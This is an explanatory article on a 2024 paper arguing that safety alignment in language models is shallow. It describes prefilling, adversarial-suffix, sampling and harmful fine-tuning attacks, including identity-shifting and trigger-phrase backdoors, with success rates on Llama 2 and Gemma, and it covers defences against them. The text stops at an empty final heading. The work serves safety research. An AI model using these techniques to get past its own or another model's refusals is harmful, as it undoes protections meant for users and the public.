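# "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" by Qi et al.

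## The paper and the ideas it relies on

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* is a machine-learning paper about why chatbots that normally refuse harmful requests are easy to push into answering them. Qi, Panda and six colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind released it as a preprint in June 2024. They argued that training a model to refuse mostly changes the first few words of its replies. Further into a reply, the model behaves much as it did before that training, so an attacker who gets it past the opening words can often get the rest of a harmful answer.

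A revised version (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, and won one of its three Outstanding Paper awards. According to ICLR (2025), the awards committee started with 36 papers that an area chair had recommended or that had exceptional scores from reviewers. All committee members then read the finalists and ranked them on criteria such as theoretical insight and experimental rigour.

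### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the request and the reply so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

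$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the reply tokens before position $t$. The formula doesn't depend on where those tokens came from, so the model still continues from them if someone else wrote them.

A base model has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied the right name and then continued with trivia about plant breeders and the calendar. An aligned model is a base model that has been trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

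Most refusal training uses three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals, token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between replies, then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. Lambert explains that RLHF tunes the response as a whole rather than the next token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses people's choices between replies, but directly raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

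Meta used a mixture of SFT and RLHF to train Llama 2, one of the two model families that Qi and colleagues measured, to refuse requests. In one experiment in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and increased the safety data in the RLHF stage from zero to about 100,000 samples. The worst replies, as scored by their own reward model, gradually disappeared. The researchers also added a safety reminder before risky prompts, collected the more careful replies, and trained the model to give those replies without the reminder. In one example, an early version wrote a scam email when asked for one. After safety RLHF, the model began its reply with "I cannot fulfill your request", a stock opening known as a refusal prefix, and then explained why.

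Qi and colleagues trace shallow safety alignment to the fact that neither SFT nor RLHF teaches the model how far into a reply its refusal should hold. People who write example replies for SFT do not write ones that start by helping with a crime and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, the model is rewarded or penalized for replies it has produced itself. Once it opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for what follows a harmful opening. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning about incentives against Llama 2's training data, which Meta has not released, but it does explain why a model could pass its safety training without learning what to do partway through a harmful reply.

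### Shallow and deep safety alignment

Qi et al. define safety alignment as shallow if training has changed the base model's output probabilities primarily "over the very first few output tokens", enough to produce a basic refusal. A model with deep safety alignment can still refuse after starting a harmful reply. The definition sets no threshold for "primarily" or "few", so shallowness is a matter of degree.

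Suppose that every harmful reply to some request opens with the same token, that refusal training has cut this token's probability to 0.001, and that the rest of the harmful reply follows it with probability 0.9. The probability of a harmful reply is then 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. A tester who sent 330 such requests would expect about 0.3 harmful replies, so they would probably see none and conclude that the model is safe. But if the first token is put in place by some other means, the rest still follows with probability 0.9, because the training didn't change that probability. Qi and colleagues use the limiting version of this case, in which the first token has probability zero and the rest is certain to follow it. Deep alignment would require a harmful continuation to remain unlikely after one harmful token, after two, and so on for many tokens.

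To find out where in a reply the training has changed a model, one needs a measure of the gap between two sets of next-token probabilities. The paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$P$ is the aligned model's probability distribution over the next token, $Q$ is the base model's, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

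In a simplified example, the vocabulary has two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. At the first position, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.8), or 1.480 − 0.139, which is about 1.34 nats. Later in the reply, the aligned model gives its two candidate tokens 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence there is about 0.005 nats, less than a two-hundredth of the first figure. A model with this profile would be shallowly aligned. Qi and colleagues report roughly this profile for Llama 2 and Google's Gemma.

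Qi and colleagues measured KL divergence along harmful answers prepared in advance, so the aligned and base models had the same harmful text before every position. A low value deep in such an answer means that the aligned model would continue about as the base model would. A high value is harder to interpret, because KL divergence shows that two models differ but not which is safer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The case for deep alignment therefore also needs tests of how a model behaves under attack. Later writers sometimes conflate the difference in probabilities with this behaviour. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which credits the paper with the first behavioural definition of the idea, describes shallow alignment as a weakness in defences that an attacker can get around within a few tokens. The original definition is about probabilities and is meant to explain why attacks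 succeed.

### Four attacks with one explanation

The paper links four kinds of attack to shallow alignment. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In an adversarial suffix attack, the attacker runs an automated search for text that makes a compliant opening likely when added to the end of a request. An attacker can also vary the sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks tokens, and generate replies until one starts without a refusal. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the aligned model further, typically on a small set of harmful examples, until it no longer refuses.

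Prefilling is exactly the toy case. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let users of its Claude models prefill replies to steer them. Suffix attacks instead add text to the prompt that leads the model to produce the harmful opening itself. The search for a suffix usually targets only the opening because that is much easier to optimize for than a complete harmful answer. Such a short target would be of little use if the model could still refuse after the opening. Random sampling sometimes produces such an opening by chance.

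Fine-tuning belongs less obviously in this group, because it alters the model itself and could in principle change its behaviour anywhere in a reply. The attack was already well known. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened the refusals, though by less. The 2024 paper argues that so little training can undo refusals because they depend on the first few tokens, which a few training steps are enough to shift.

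### How the paper counts a harmful reply

Nearly all the paper's results are percentages of harmful replies, and they depend on HEx-PHI, a benchmark from the 2023 fine-tuning study. It contains 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. Qi, Zeng and colleagues based the categories on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. They left out a few prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis, because the models they tried mostly complied with those requests anyway. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) still uses HEx-PHI for safety evaluation.

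The judge is another language model, GPT-4. It receives the usage policy, the request, the reply and a scoring guide, and rates the reply from 1 (a refusal or redirection) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the request). Only a 5 counts as harmful. The share of 5s is called the harmfulness rate when nobody is attacking the model and the attack success rate (ASR) under attack. A reply with plainly prohibited content that falls short of what the user wanted gets a 4 and counts as safe, so the percentages probably understate how often a model produces something it should not.

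Searching replies for phrases like "I'm sorry" would be simpler, but it would work poorly here because the question is whether the opening of a reply determines the rest. Meta's red-teamers found that some intermediate versions of Llama 2 would say that content was inappropriate and then provide it. A phrase search would count such a reply as safe.

To test the judge, four of the 2023 authors scored 400 replies by hand. Their agreement with GPT-4 on the exact score was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.539 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.792 when they sorted replies only into harmful and not harmful, but they drew that line at a score of 3, while the published rates draw it at 5. The replies also came from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, not from Llama 2 or Gemma. Differences of a few percentage points in an ASR therefore deserve little weight,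 but the large gaps that support the paper's argument are much more reliable.

### What came before, and what was new

Researchers suspected before this paper that alignment training changes less than it seems to. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training on text, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. As evidence, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples, and human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful requests, but the model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

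Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had aligned models answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each token in the aligned model's output. The token ranked first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. The exceptions were largely stylistic, including words of apology and refusal. The KL divergence between the two models also shrank as a reply went on, a pattern that Qi and colleagues later reported for harmful answers.

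Lin and colleagues' finding is slightly different, however, because they followed replies that the aligned model had written, mostly to everyday requests. A base model given half of a polite, well-organized answer can be expected to continue in the same way, so convergence there is no cause for alarm. Convergence is more worrying halfway through a harmful answer, where the aligned model should behave differently from the base model.

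The broader hypothesis has had a mixed reception. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined, so supporters and critics ended up arguing about different things. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to isolate and measure the superficial part of alignment, and finds that it accounts for much of what alignment adds, especially in safety, but not all of it. The claim that safety alignment is shallow is narrower than what either paper addresses, and easier to test, because it concerns one behaviour and specifies where in the reply to look for it.

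Qi and colleagues wrote that earlier attacks had already exploited forms of the weakness, and they cited other researchers who had noticed similar token-by-token patterns. They claimed as new a single explanation for several known attacks, along with two changes to training that the explanation suggested. Their wording on how widely it applies varies. In the preprint's abstract, they used shallow alignment to "help explain" several vulnerabilities, while in the conference abstract they described it as "universally" contributing to them. In the introduction to the conference version, they added that the explanation does not hold "universally for all vulnerabilities". This qualification matters because the paper's survey of known attacks includes persuading a model with arguments and deleting some of its internal weights, neither of which is among the four attacks they set out to explain.

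## What the measurements of Llama 2 and Gemma show

Qi and colleagues measured versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with about seven billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). Meta and Google had published a base and an aligned version of each, so outsiders could compare the two. These 2024 results come from small models that are now several generations old, and they are not direct evidence about current frontier models.

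### Stock refusals

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". To see how much these openings matter by themselves, Qi and colleagues started each of the base models' replies with a refusal prefix and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge scored as harmful.

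| Opening supplied | Llama 2 base | Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With no opening supplied, the aligned models scored 0% (Llama 2) and 2.1% (Gemma), so starting the base models' replies with five or six words of refusal closed nearly all of the gap. This works because text that begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it, and a base model has already learned that pattern from ordinary writing.

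A developer could therefore train a model to pass this benchmark by teaching it only to open with a refusal. But the test doesn't show that Meta or Google did so, since a model that could refuse at any point in its reply would also open with a refusal. The stock words also don't seem to be essential. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) picked out 50 tokens, including "I" and "cannot", that refusal training had made more likely in the newer model Qwen2.5-7B. Boosting those tokens throughout the reply cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, but blocking them raised it only to 41.5%.

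### Divergence along a harmful answer

To test whether the aligned models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers written by a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had stopped refusing harmful requests in the 2023 fine-tuning study. They had one answer for each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests. For each token in an answer, they gave the aligned model and its base model the request and the answer's preceding tokens, then computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

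For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi et al. conclude that refusal training mostly changed the models' predictions for those first tokens.

Shallow alignment would produce a falling curve, but other things could too. Two models given the same hundred tokens of an answer share a lot of context, so they will often make similar predictions about the next word whatever their safety training. Lin and colleagues had already found a similar decline on everyday requests. Some of the divergence may also reflect style. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined the tokens to which base models still gave more probability than aligned models did, and found that they were mostly formatting and punctuation.

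Later work has refined the test. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a training method for reasoning models, runs it on general data as well as safety data. The divergence stayed high throughout the safety data and very low on the general data, which a change of style alone would be unlikely to produce. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe reply at each position. This shows the direction of the change, which KL divergence does not. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 after the paper's staged version of DPO and 3.3 after standard DPO, so even the standard method had some effect well past the opening of the reply.

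### From prefilling to suffixes and sampling

If an aligned model behaves like its base model after a harmful opening, it should continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of each prepared harmful answer. They left out the system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation) because the attack generally succeeds more often without it.

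The ASR was 0% with nothing prefilled, 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, which is the paper's most direct evidence that Llama 2's refusals depended on its opening words.

In an appendix, the ASR falls back to about 48% with 80 or 160 tokens prefilled, so at every length a large share of replies missed the judge's top score. Some of these may have been refusals and others poor or partial answers, but the published rates don't separate the two. For a rough comparison, the base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully with no prefilling. Llama 2's safety training probably still had some influence after the opening, though much less than at the start.

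The paper extends the explanation to suffix and sampling attacks by inference from how those attacks operate. Both attacks worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Adversarial suffixes had an ASR of 36.5% on HEx-PHI, averaged over the three most successful of ten searches. For the sampling attack, the researchers generated replies under many settings and kept the most unsafe one for each request, which gave an ASR of 54.9%. They did not trace successful replies to check whether a changed opening made the difference.

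That inference is stronger for suffixes, because the search explicitly targets the opening. The sampling result would look much the same under other explanations. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, for whatever reason, 100 replies would include at least one harmful reply about 63% of the time. The paper's first training experiment is a better test of both links, because it examines whether deeper alignment blocks the attacks.

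### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, in batches of 64, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) during training. The ASR rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two gradient steps (updates to the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes a loss that adds up over the tokens of each training answer:

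$$-\sum_{t}\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of 0.001 contributes about 6.9 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1. An aligned model gives very little probability to a harmful opening, so the opening should dominate the loss. As expected, loss was highest at the first few positions. The gradient, which determines how much each token changes the weights, was also largest there. The researchers then had the partly fine-tuned models answer HEx-PHI requests and compared their token probabilities with the original aligned model's at each position in the replies. The biggest changes were also at the start.

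The loss and gradient results largely restate the earlier finding that the aligned model resists a harmful opening more than a harmful continuation. The last comparison adds new information but doesn't establish that the early changes cause the whole failure, because a model uses the same weights at every position. An update driven by the first token can therefore alter the model's behaviour a hundred tokens later.

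Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report an experiment that helps separate the two. They gave two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training, one with about 10,000 safety examples and the other with only 256. They then fine-tuned both on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The ASR rose from 0% to 59.6% in the first version and to 85.7% in the second. When they supplied a refusal opening such as "I'm sorry", those rates fell to 2.12% and 34.85%. Restoring the opening was almost enough to restore safety in the first version, but the second still produced harmful content in over a third of cases, so the damage there must have gone further than the opening.

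Alpaca contains no intentionally harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also studied how harmless data can weaken safety using two other datasets. Samsum contains dialogues to summarize, and SQL Create Context contains questions to turn into database queries. Ten gradient steps of fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.1% with Samsum and to 13.6% with SQL Create Context. More than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5% and 14.9%, so nearly 90% of the increase came in the first 10 steps.

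Aligned models also tend to open ordinary replies with a cheerful offer to help, while Samsum and SQL answers begin directly with the summary or the query. Qi et al. hypothesize that because the model gives these direct openings little probability, the first training steps sharply change its predictions for the opening tokens. These changes may then affect refusals, which depend on the same positions.

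One of the paper's control experiments supports part of this. Raising the learning rate (the size of the steps) gradually over the first 10 steps cut the final ASR from 23.4% to 3.8% on Samsum and from 15.4% to 3.3% on SQL, and the model learned the tasks just as well. Large early steps evidently caused most of the damage, but the control doesn't show that the opening tokens were the reason. With the harmful examples, the ASR was about the same without the gradual increase (88.9%) as with it (89.4%). Harmful and harmless fine-tuning may therefore need partly different explanations.

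Gemma lost almost no safety on the harmless datasets, with an ASR of at most 2.9%. But the researchers trained it at a quarter of Llama 2's learning rate, so the difference may not be due to the model itself. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, likewise argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that others had attributed to an unavoidable trade-off. Guo and colleagues found limits to such remedies when they tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, its ASR was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning, but the ASR with LoRA rose to 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

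### Explanations from the geometry of training

Some researchers explain this fragility by how training moves a model's weights, with no reference to positions in a reply. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, treat the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Safety, in their account, is sensitive to movement in only a few directions. For a small movement $\Delta\theta$, the loss of alignment is approximately

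$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. A random movement in so large a space would almost entirely miss the sensitive directions, so harmless fine-tuning ought to be safe.

Their answer to the puzzle is that training does not follow a straight line. If $g$ is the gradient at the start, the movement after a short time $t$ is

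$$\Delta\theta(t) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + \dots$$

Even if the first term avoids the sensitive directions, the second can bend the path towards them. Movement in those directions then grows with $t^2$. The loss of alignment depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$, and doubling a short training run would multiply it by about 16.

Springer and colleagues describe such degradation as inevitable, but their theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the bending occurs, meaning that the second term points into the sensitive directions. They did not measure whether it does, because that required too much computation. In experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, they tested other parts of the theory and found, as it predicted, that sensitivity was concentrated in few directions. With full fine-tuning, a score for how far the weights had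 moved in those directions mostly distinguished damaging datasets from harmless ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. Under LoRA, two harmless datasets left Llama's average harmfulness practically unchanged, at 1.10 on a five-point scale compared with 1.11 before.

The fourth-power law also fits poorly with the Samsum and SQL results, where most of the damage came almost at once. The two do not strictly conflict, because the law describes only the beginning of training and concerns probabilities rather than ASR. The theory also allows for a simpler case in which the first gradient already points in a sensitive direction. If the opening tokens work as Qi and colleagues suppose, their harmless datasets probably belong to that case, and the bending is not needed to explain the damage.

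Geometric accounts do not yet agree. Springer and colleagues place aligned models in a region where safety is sharply sensitive to movement in certain directions. Guo and colleagues also find only a few sensitive directions, but report that refusal training made the model roughly a hundred times less sensitive by their measure. Harmless fine-tuning then raised sensitivity again in the last layers. Their measure uses gradients on refusals, which tend to shrink as a model becomes confident in refusing, so some of the drop in sensitivity is expected.

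*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) comes closer to the token-based explanation. It derives how a step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of a safe reply, and splits the change into a "driving force" from the new training data and a "rebound force" from the model's existing behavior. For a mostly safe model, the rebound works against safety, and it is stronger when safe replies are all alike. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible next token among safe replies. That sum is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. A model that opens 96% of its replies with a stock phrase would therefore be especially easy to push back toward unsafe replies.

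Their formula also gives the most weight to positions where the reply could still turn out either safe or unsafe. It multiplies the probability that the reply will end up safe by the probability that it won't, which gives 0.25 when the chances are even but only about 0.01 when a safe ending is 99% certain. For a model whose first words usually determine whether the reply is safe, changes to those words matter most. The theory complements the claim that alignment is shallow by offering a reason why shallow alignment would be fragile.

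To test the prediction about variety, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide mix of styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or everyday instructions. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on more uniform refusals lost their safety faster in both cases. The researchers call this "consistency evidence", since they could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, and their main theorem covers supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF or DPO.

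## What the two training experiments show

If refusals fail because they depend on the opening of a reply, a developer could train the model to refuse later in a reply as well, or accept that the opening matters most and keep further training from changing it. Qi and colleagues tried both. The methods are useful as defences, and the results also test the explanation, because each method should block particular attacks if the explanation is right.

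### Training a model to recover

A recovery example is a training text in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. To create these examples, Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from an existing human-written set for probing models' weaknesses, and made sure that none overlapped with their test benchmarks. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated a refusal to each request, and a copy of the model that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning generated a harmful answer.

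They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to minimize

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big]\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

In the first term, $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $r$ is the refusal. In half of the cases $k$ was zero, giving an ordinary refusal example. In the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100, so the harmful answer broke off, often mid-sentence, and the refusal followed with no transition. The loss counted only the refusal tokens, so the model was trained to refuse after a harmful opening but not to write one.

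The second term is meant to preserve usefulness. It pairs everyday instructions $x'$ from Alpaca with the original model's answers $y'$, which trains the model to keep answering as before. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones. Ten passes through the 256 triplets take only about 160 gradient steps.

The retrained model was much harder to attack. With 40 harmful tokens prefilled, the ASR fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. For adversarial suffixes, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, the benchmark the attack's inventors had used, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. For the sampling attack, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI.

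The prefilling result is the least surprising of the three because the attack closely resembles the training. The requests were new and a different model had written the harmful openings, but the training had included hundreds of replies that began in much the same way. The other two results are more informative because the training included no suffixes or unusual sampling settings. If those attacks work by getting the model past its opening refusal, training it to refuse later should make it more resistant to them, and the trained model was more resistant to both.

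On AdvBench, the model's refusal rate under suffix attacks rose from 34% to 81%. Qi and colleagues attribute about 30% of that gain to replies that refused at once, and about 70%, or roughly 33 of the 47 percentage points, to replies that began by agreeing and then refused. The training was supposed to teach this recovery partway through a reply. This result is the best evidence in the paper that suffix attacks depend on shallow alignment.

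The remaining 14 points may come from extra practice at refusing. Half of the safety examples were plain refusals, and training on more of these could make any model quicker to refuse. The published comparisons don't include a control model trained on the same 256 refusals without harmful openings, which would have separated this effect from that of the openings. The suffix test was also weaker than it could have been. The researchers ran a fresh search against the retrained model, but the search still aimed only for a compliant opening, which the retrained model had learned to recover from.

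The training made the model only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, the score fell from 51.8 to 49.5. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming moved by 1.3 points or less, some up and some down. None of the six benchmarks specifically measures needless refusals of harmless requests, a plausible side effect of this kind of training.

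### How deep the protection goes

The KL divergence between the retrained model and the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers than for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, as expected if the change is deeper. A more informative experiment varied the maximum length of the harmful openings used in training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, in per cent) for different numbers of prefilled tokens, with the AlpacaEval score in the last column.

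| Longest opening in training | 5 prefilled | 20 prefilled | 40 prefilled | 160 prefilled | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 50.9 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 | 50.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 50.1 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 49.5 |

A model trained to recover from harmful openings of at most five tokens did so reliably after five tokens, but after 40 it was nearly as vulnerable as many unprotected models, with an ASR of 41.8%. Training on longer openings protected models against longer prefills, including some beyond the trained length, though the protection weakened at greater lengths. The comparison is also a partial control for the prefilling result. The retrained models all learned from the same refusals to the same requests, so extra refusal training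 alone can't explain why those trained on longer openings did better.

It is less clear what the models learned. A model that had learned a general rule, such as "stop whenever the text so far is harmful", should have applied it at any depth. The fading with depth suggests that they learned something narrower. But the first five tokens of a harmful answer may contain nothing harmful, so the models trained on the shortest openings perhaps could not have learned the general rule.

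Changing the share of safety examples with a harmful opening had less effect. When every safety example had one, the ASR with 40 tokens prefilled fell further, to 2.4%, and the AlpacaEval score fell to 48.7. Although that model saw no plain refusals during retraining, it produced no harmful replies when nothing was prefilled.

At about the same time, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had the same aim but altered a model's internal representations of harmful text instead of training it on refusals. Their method cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 84.9% to 3.3%, measured on a different benchmark.

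### A loss that holds the opening in place

The second experiment starts from the finding that fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens most. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if those changes are what undo the refusals, then limiting them should keep the model safe even while it trains on harmful data. Their method, constrained fine-tuning, replaces the ordinary loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

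Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model it started from, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model's predictions at position $t$ close to the aligned model's. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

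The effect of $\beta_t$ is easier to see in the gradient. Let

$$\Delta_t = \ln \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so that $\Delta_t$ is zero at the start and becomes negative as training makes the token more likely. Because $-\ln\sigma(-z) = \ln(1+e^{z})$, the loss at position $t$ equals $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t})$. Its derivative with respect to $\Delta_t$ is $2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$. Training affects $\Delta_t$ only through $-\ln\pi_\theta$, so the gradient is

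$$-\,2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Ordinary fine-tuning has the gradient $-\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$. The new loss simply multiplies it by a weight, $w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$.

At the start, $\Delta_t$ is zero and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues included the factor $2/\beta_t$ in the loss for this reason. Suppose training then raises a token's log-probability by 3, making the token about 20 times as likely. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight falls to $2\sigma(-6)$, or about 0.005, and the token contributes almost nothing to further training. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is $2\sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.85, and training continues nearly as usual. At the first position, where $\beta_t$ is 0.5, the weight is about 0.36.

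The weight falls to one half once the token's probability has grown by a factor of $3^{1/\beta_t}$. This factor is 9 for the first token, about 1.7 for the second to fifth, and 59,049 for later tokens. The limit on later tokens therefore rarely matters unless the token started out extremely unlikely.

### Results against harmful training data

Qi and colleagues tested the method on three fine-tuning attacks from the 2023 study. The first uses the same 100 harmful examples as the earlier measurements. The second, identity shifting, trains the model to describe itself as completely obedient and to open its replies by agreeing, but its training data contains no harmful answers. The third plants a backdoor, so that the model refuses harmful requests unless a secret trigger phrase is present.

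On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples and 4.6% after constrained fine-tuning. The respective rates were 79.5% and 8.1% for identity shifting, and 90.9% and 10.9% for the backdoor with its trigger present. Results for Gemma were similar, with rates of 81.6% and 1.9% on the harmful examples.

The method is useful only if the model can still learn legitimate tasks. On Samsum and SQL Create Context, the constrained Llama 2 scored within two points of the ordinarily fine-tuned one. The gap was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the improvement. The constraint also had little harm to prevent there, because ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K had raised the ASR only to 3.3%.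 Gemma showed no such loss of accuracy.

To check whether the stricter constraint on the opening tokens was responsible, the researchers also tried a single $\beta$ for all positions. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ASR after training on harmful examples was 86.2%, about as bad as with no constraint. With $\beta$ at 2, it was 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%, far below where the model had started. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ASR was 7.2% after training on harmful examples and 24.3% on the triggered backdoor. Both were worse than with the mixed setting, and GSM8K accuracy was lower too.

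The cleanest comparison in the experiment is with the version that sets the constraint strength to 0.1 at every token. Both versions treat every token after the fifth identically, and constraining the first five more tightly lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 86.2% to 4.6%. Tightening the constraint on those five tokens is therefore enough to block most of this attack. The experiment doesn't show whether those positions are special, because no run tightened the constraint on five later tokens instead. The opening tokens also produce the largest gradients, so constraining them removes a large part of the training signal for the whole network.

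The method also does not make alignment deeper. Training can still raise the probability of a harmful continuation because the constraint is weak after the fifth token. A model trained this way might refuse a plain request but give a more harmful answer than it did before training if someone supplies its opening words. The paper reports no prefilling tests on the constrained models, so the size of this risk is unknown.

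### How much the warm-up contributes

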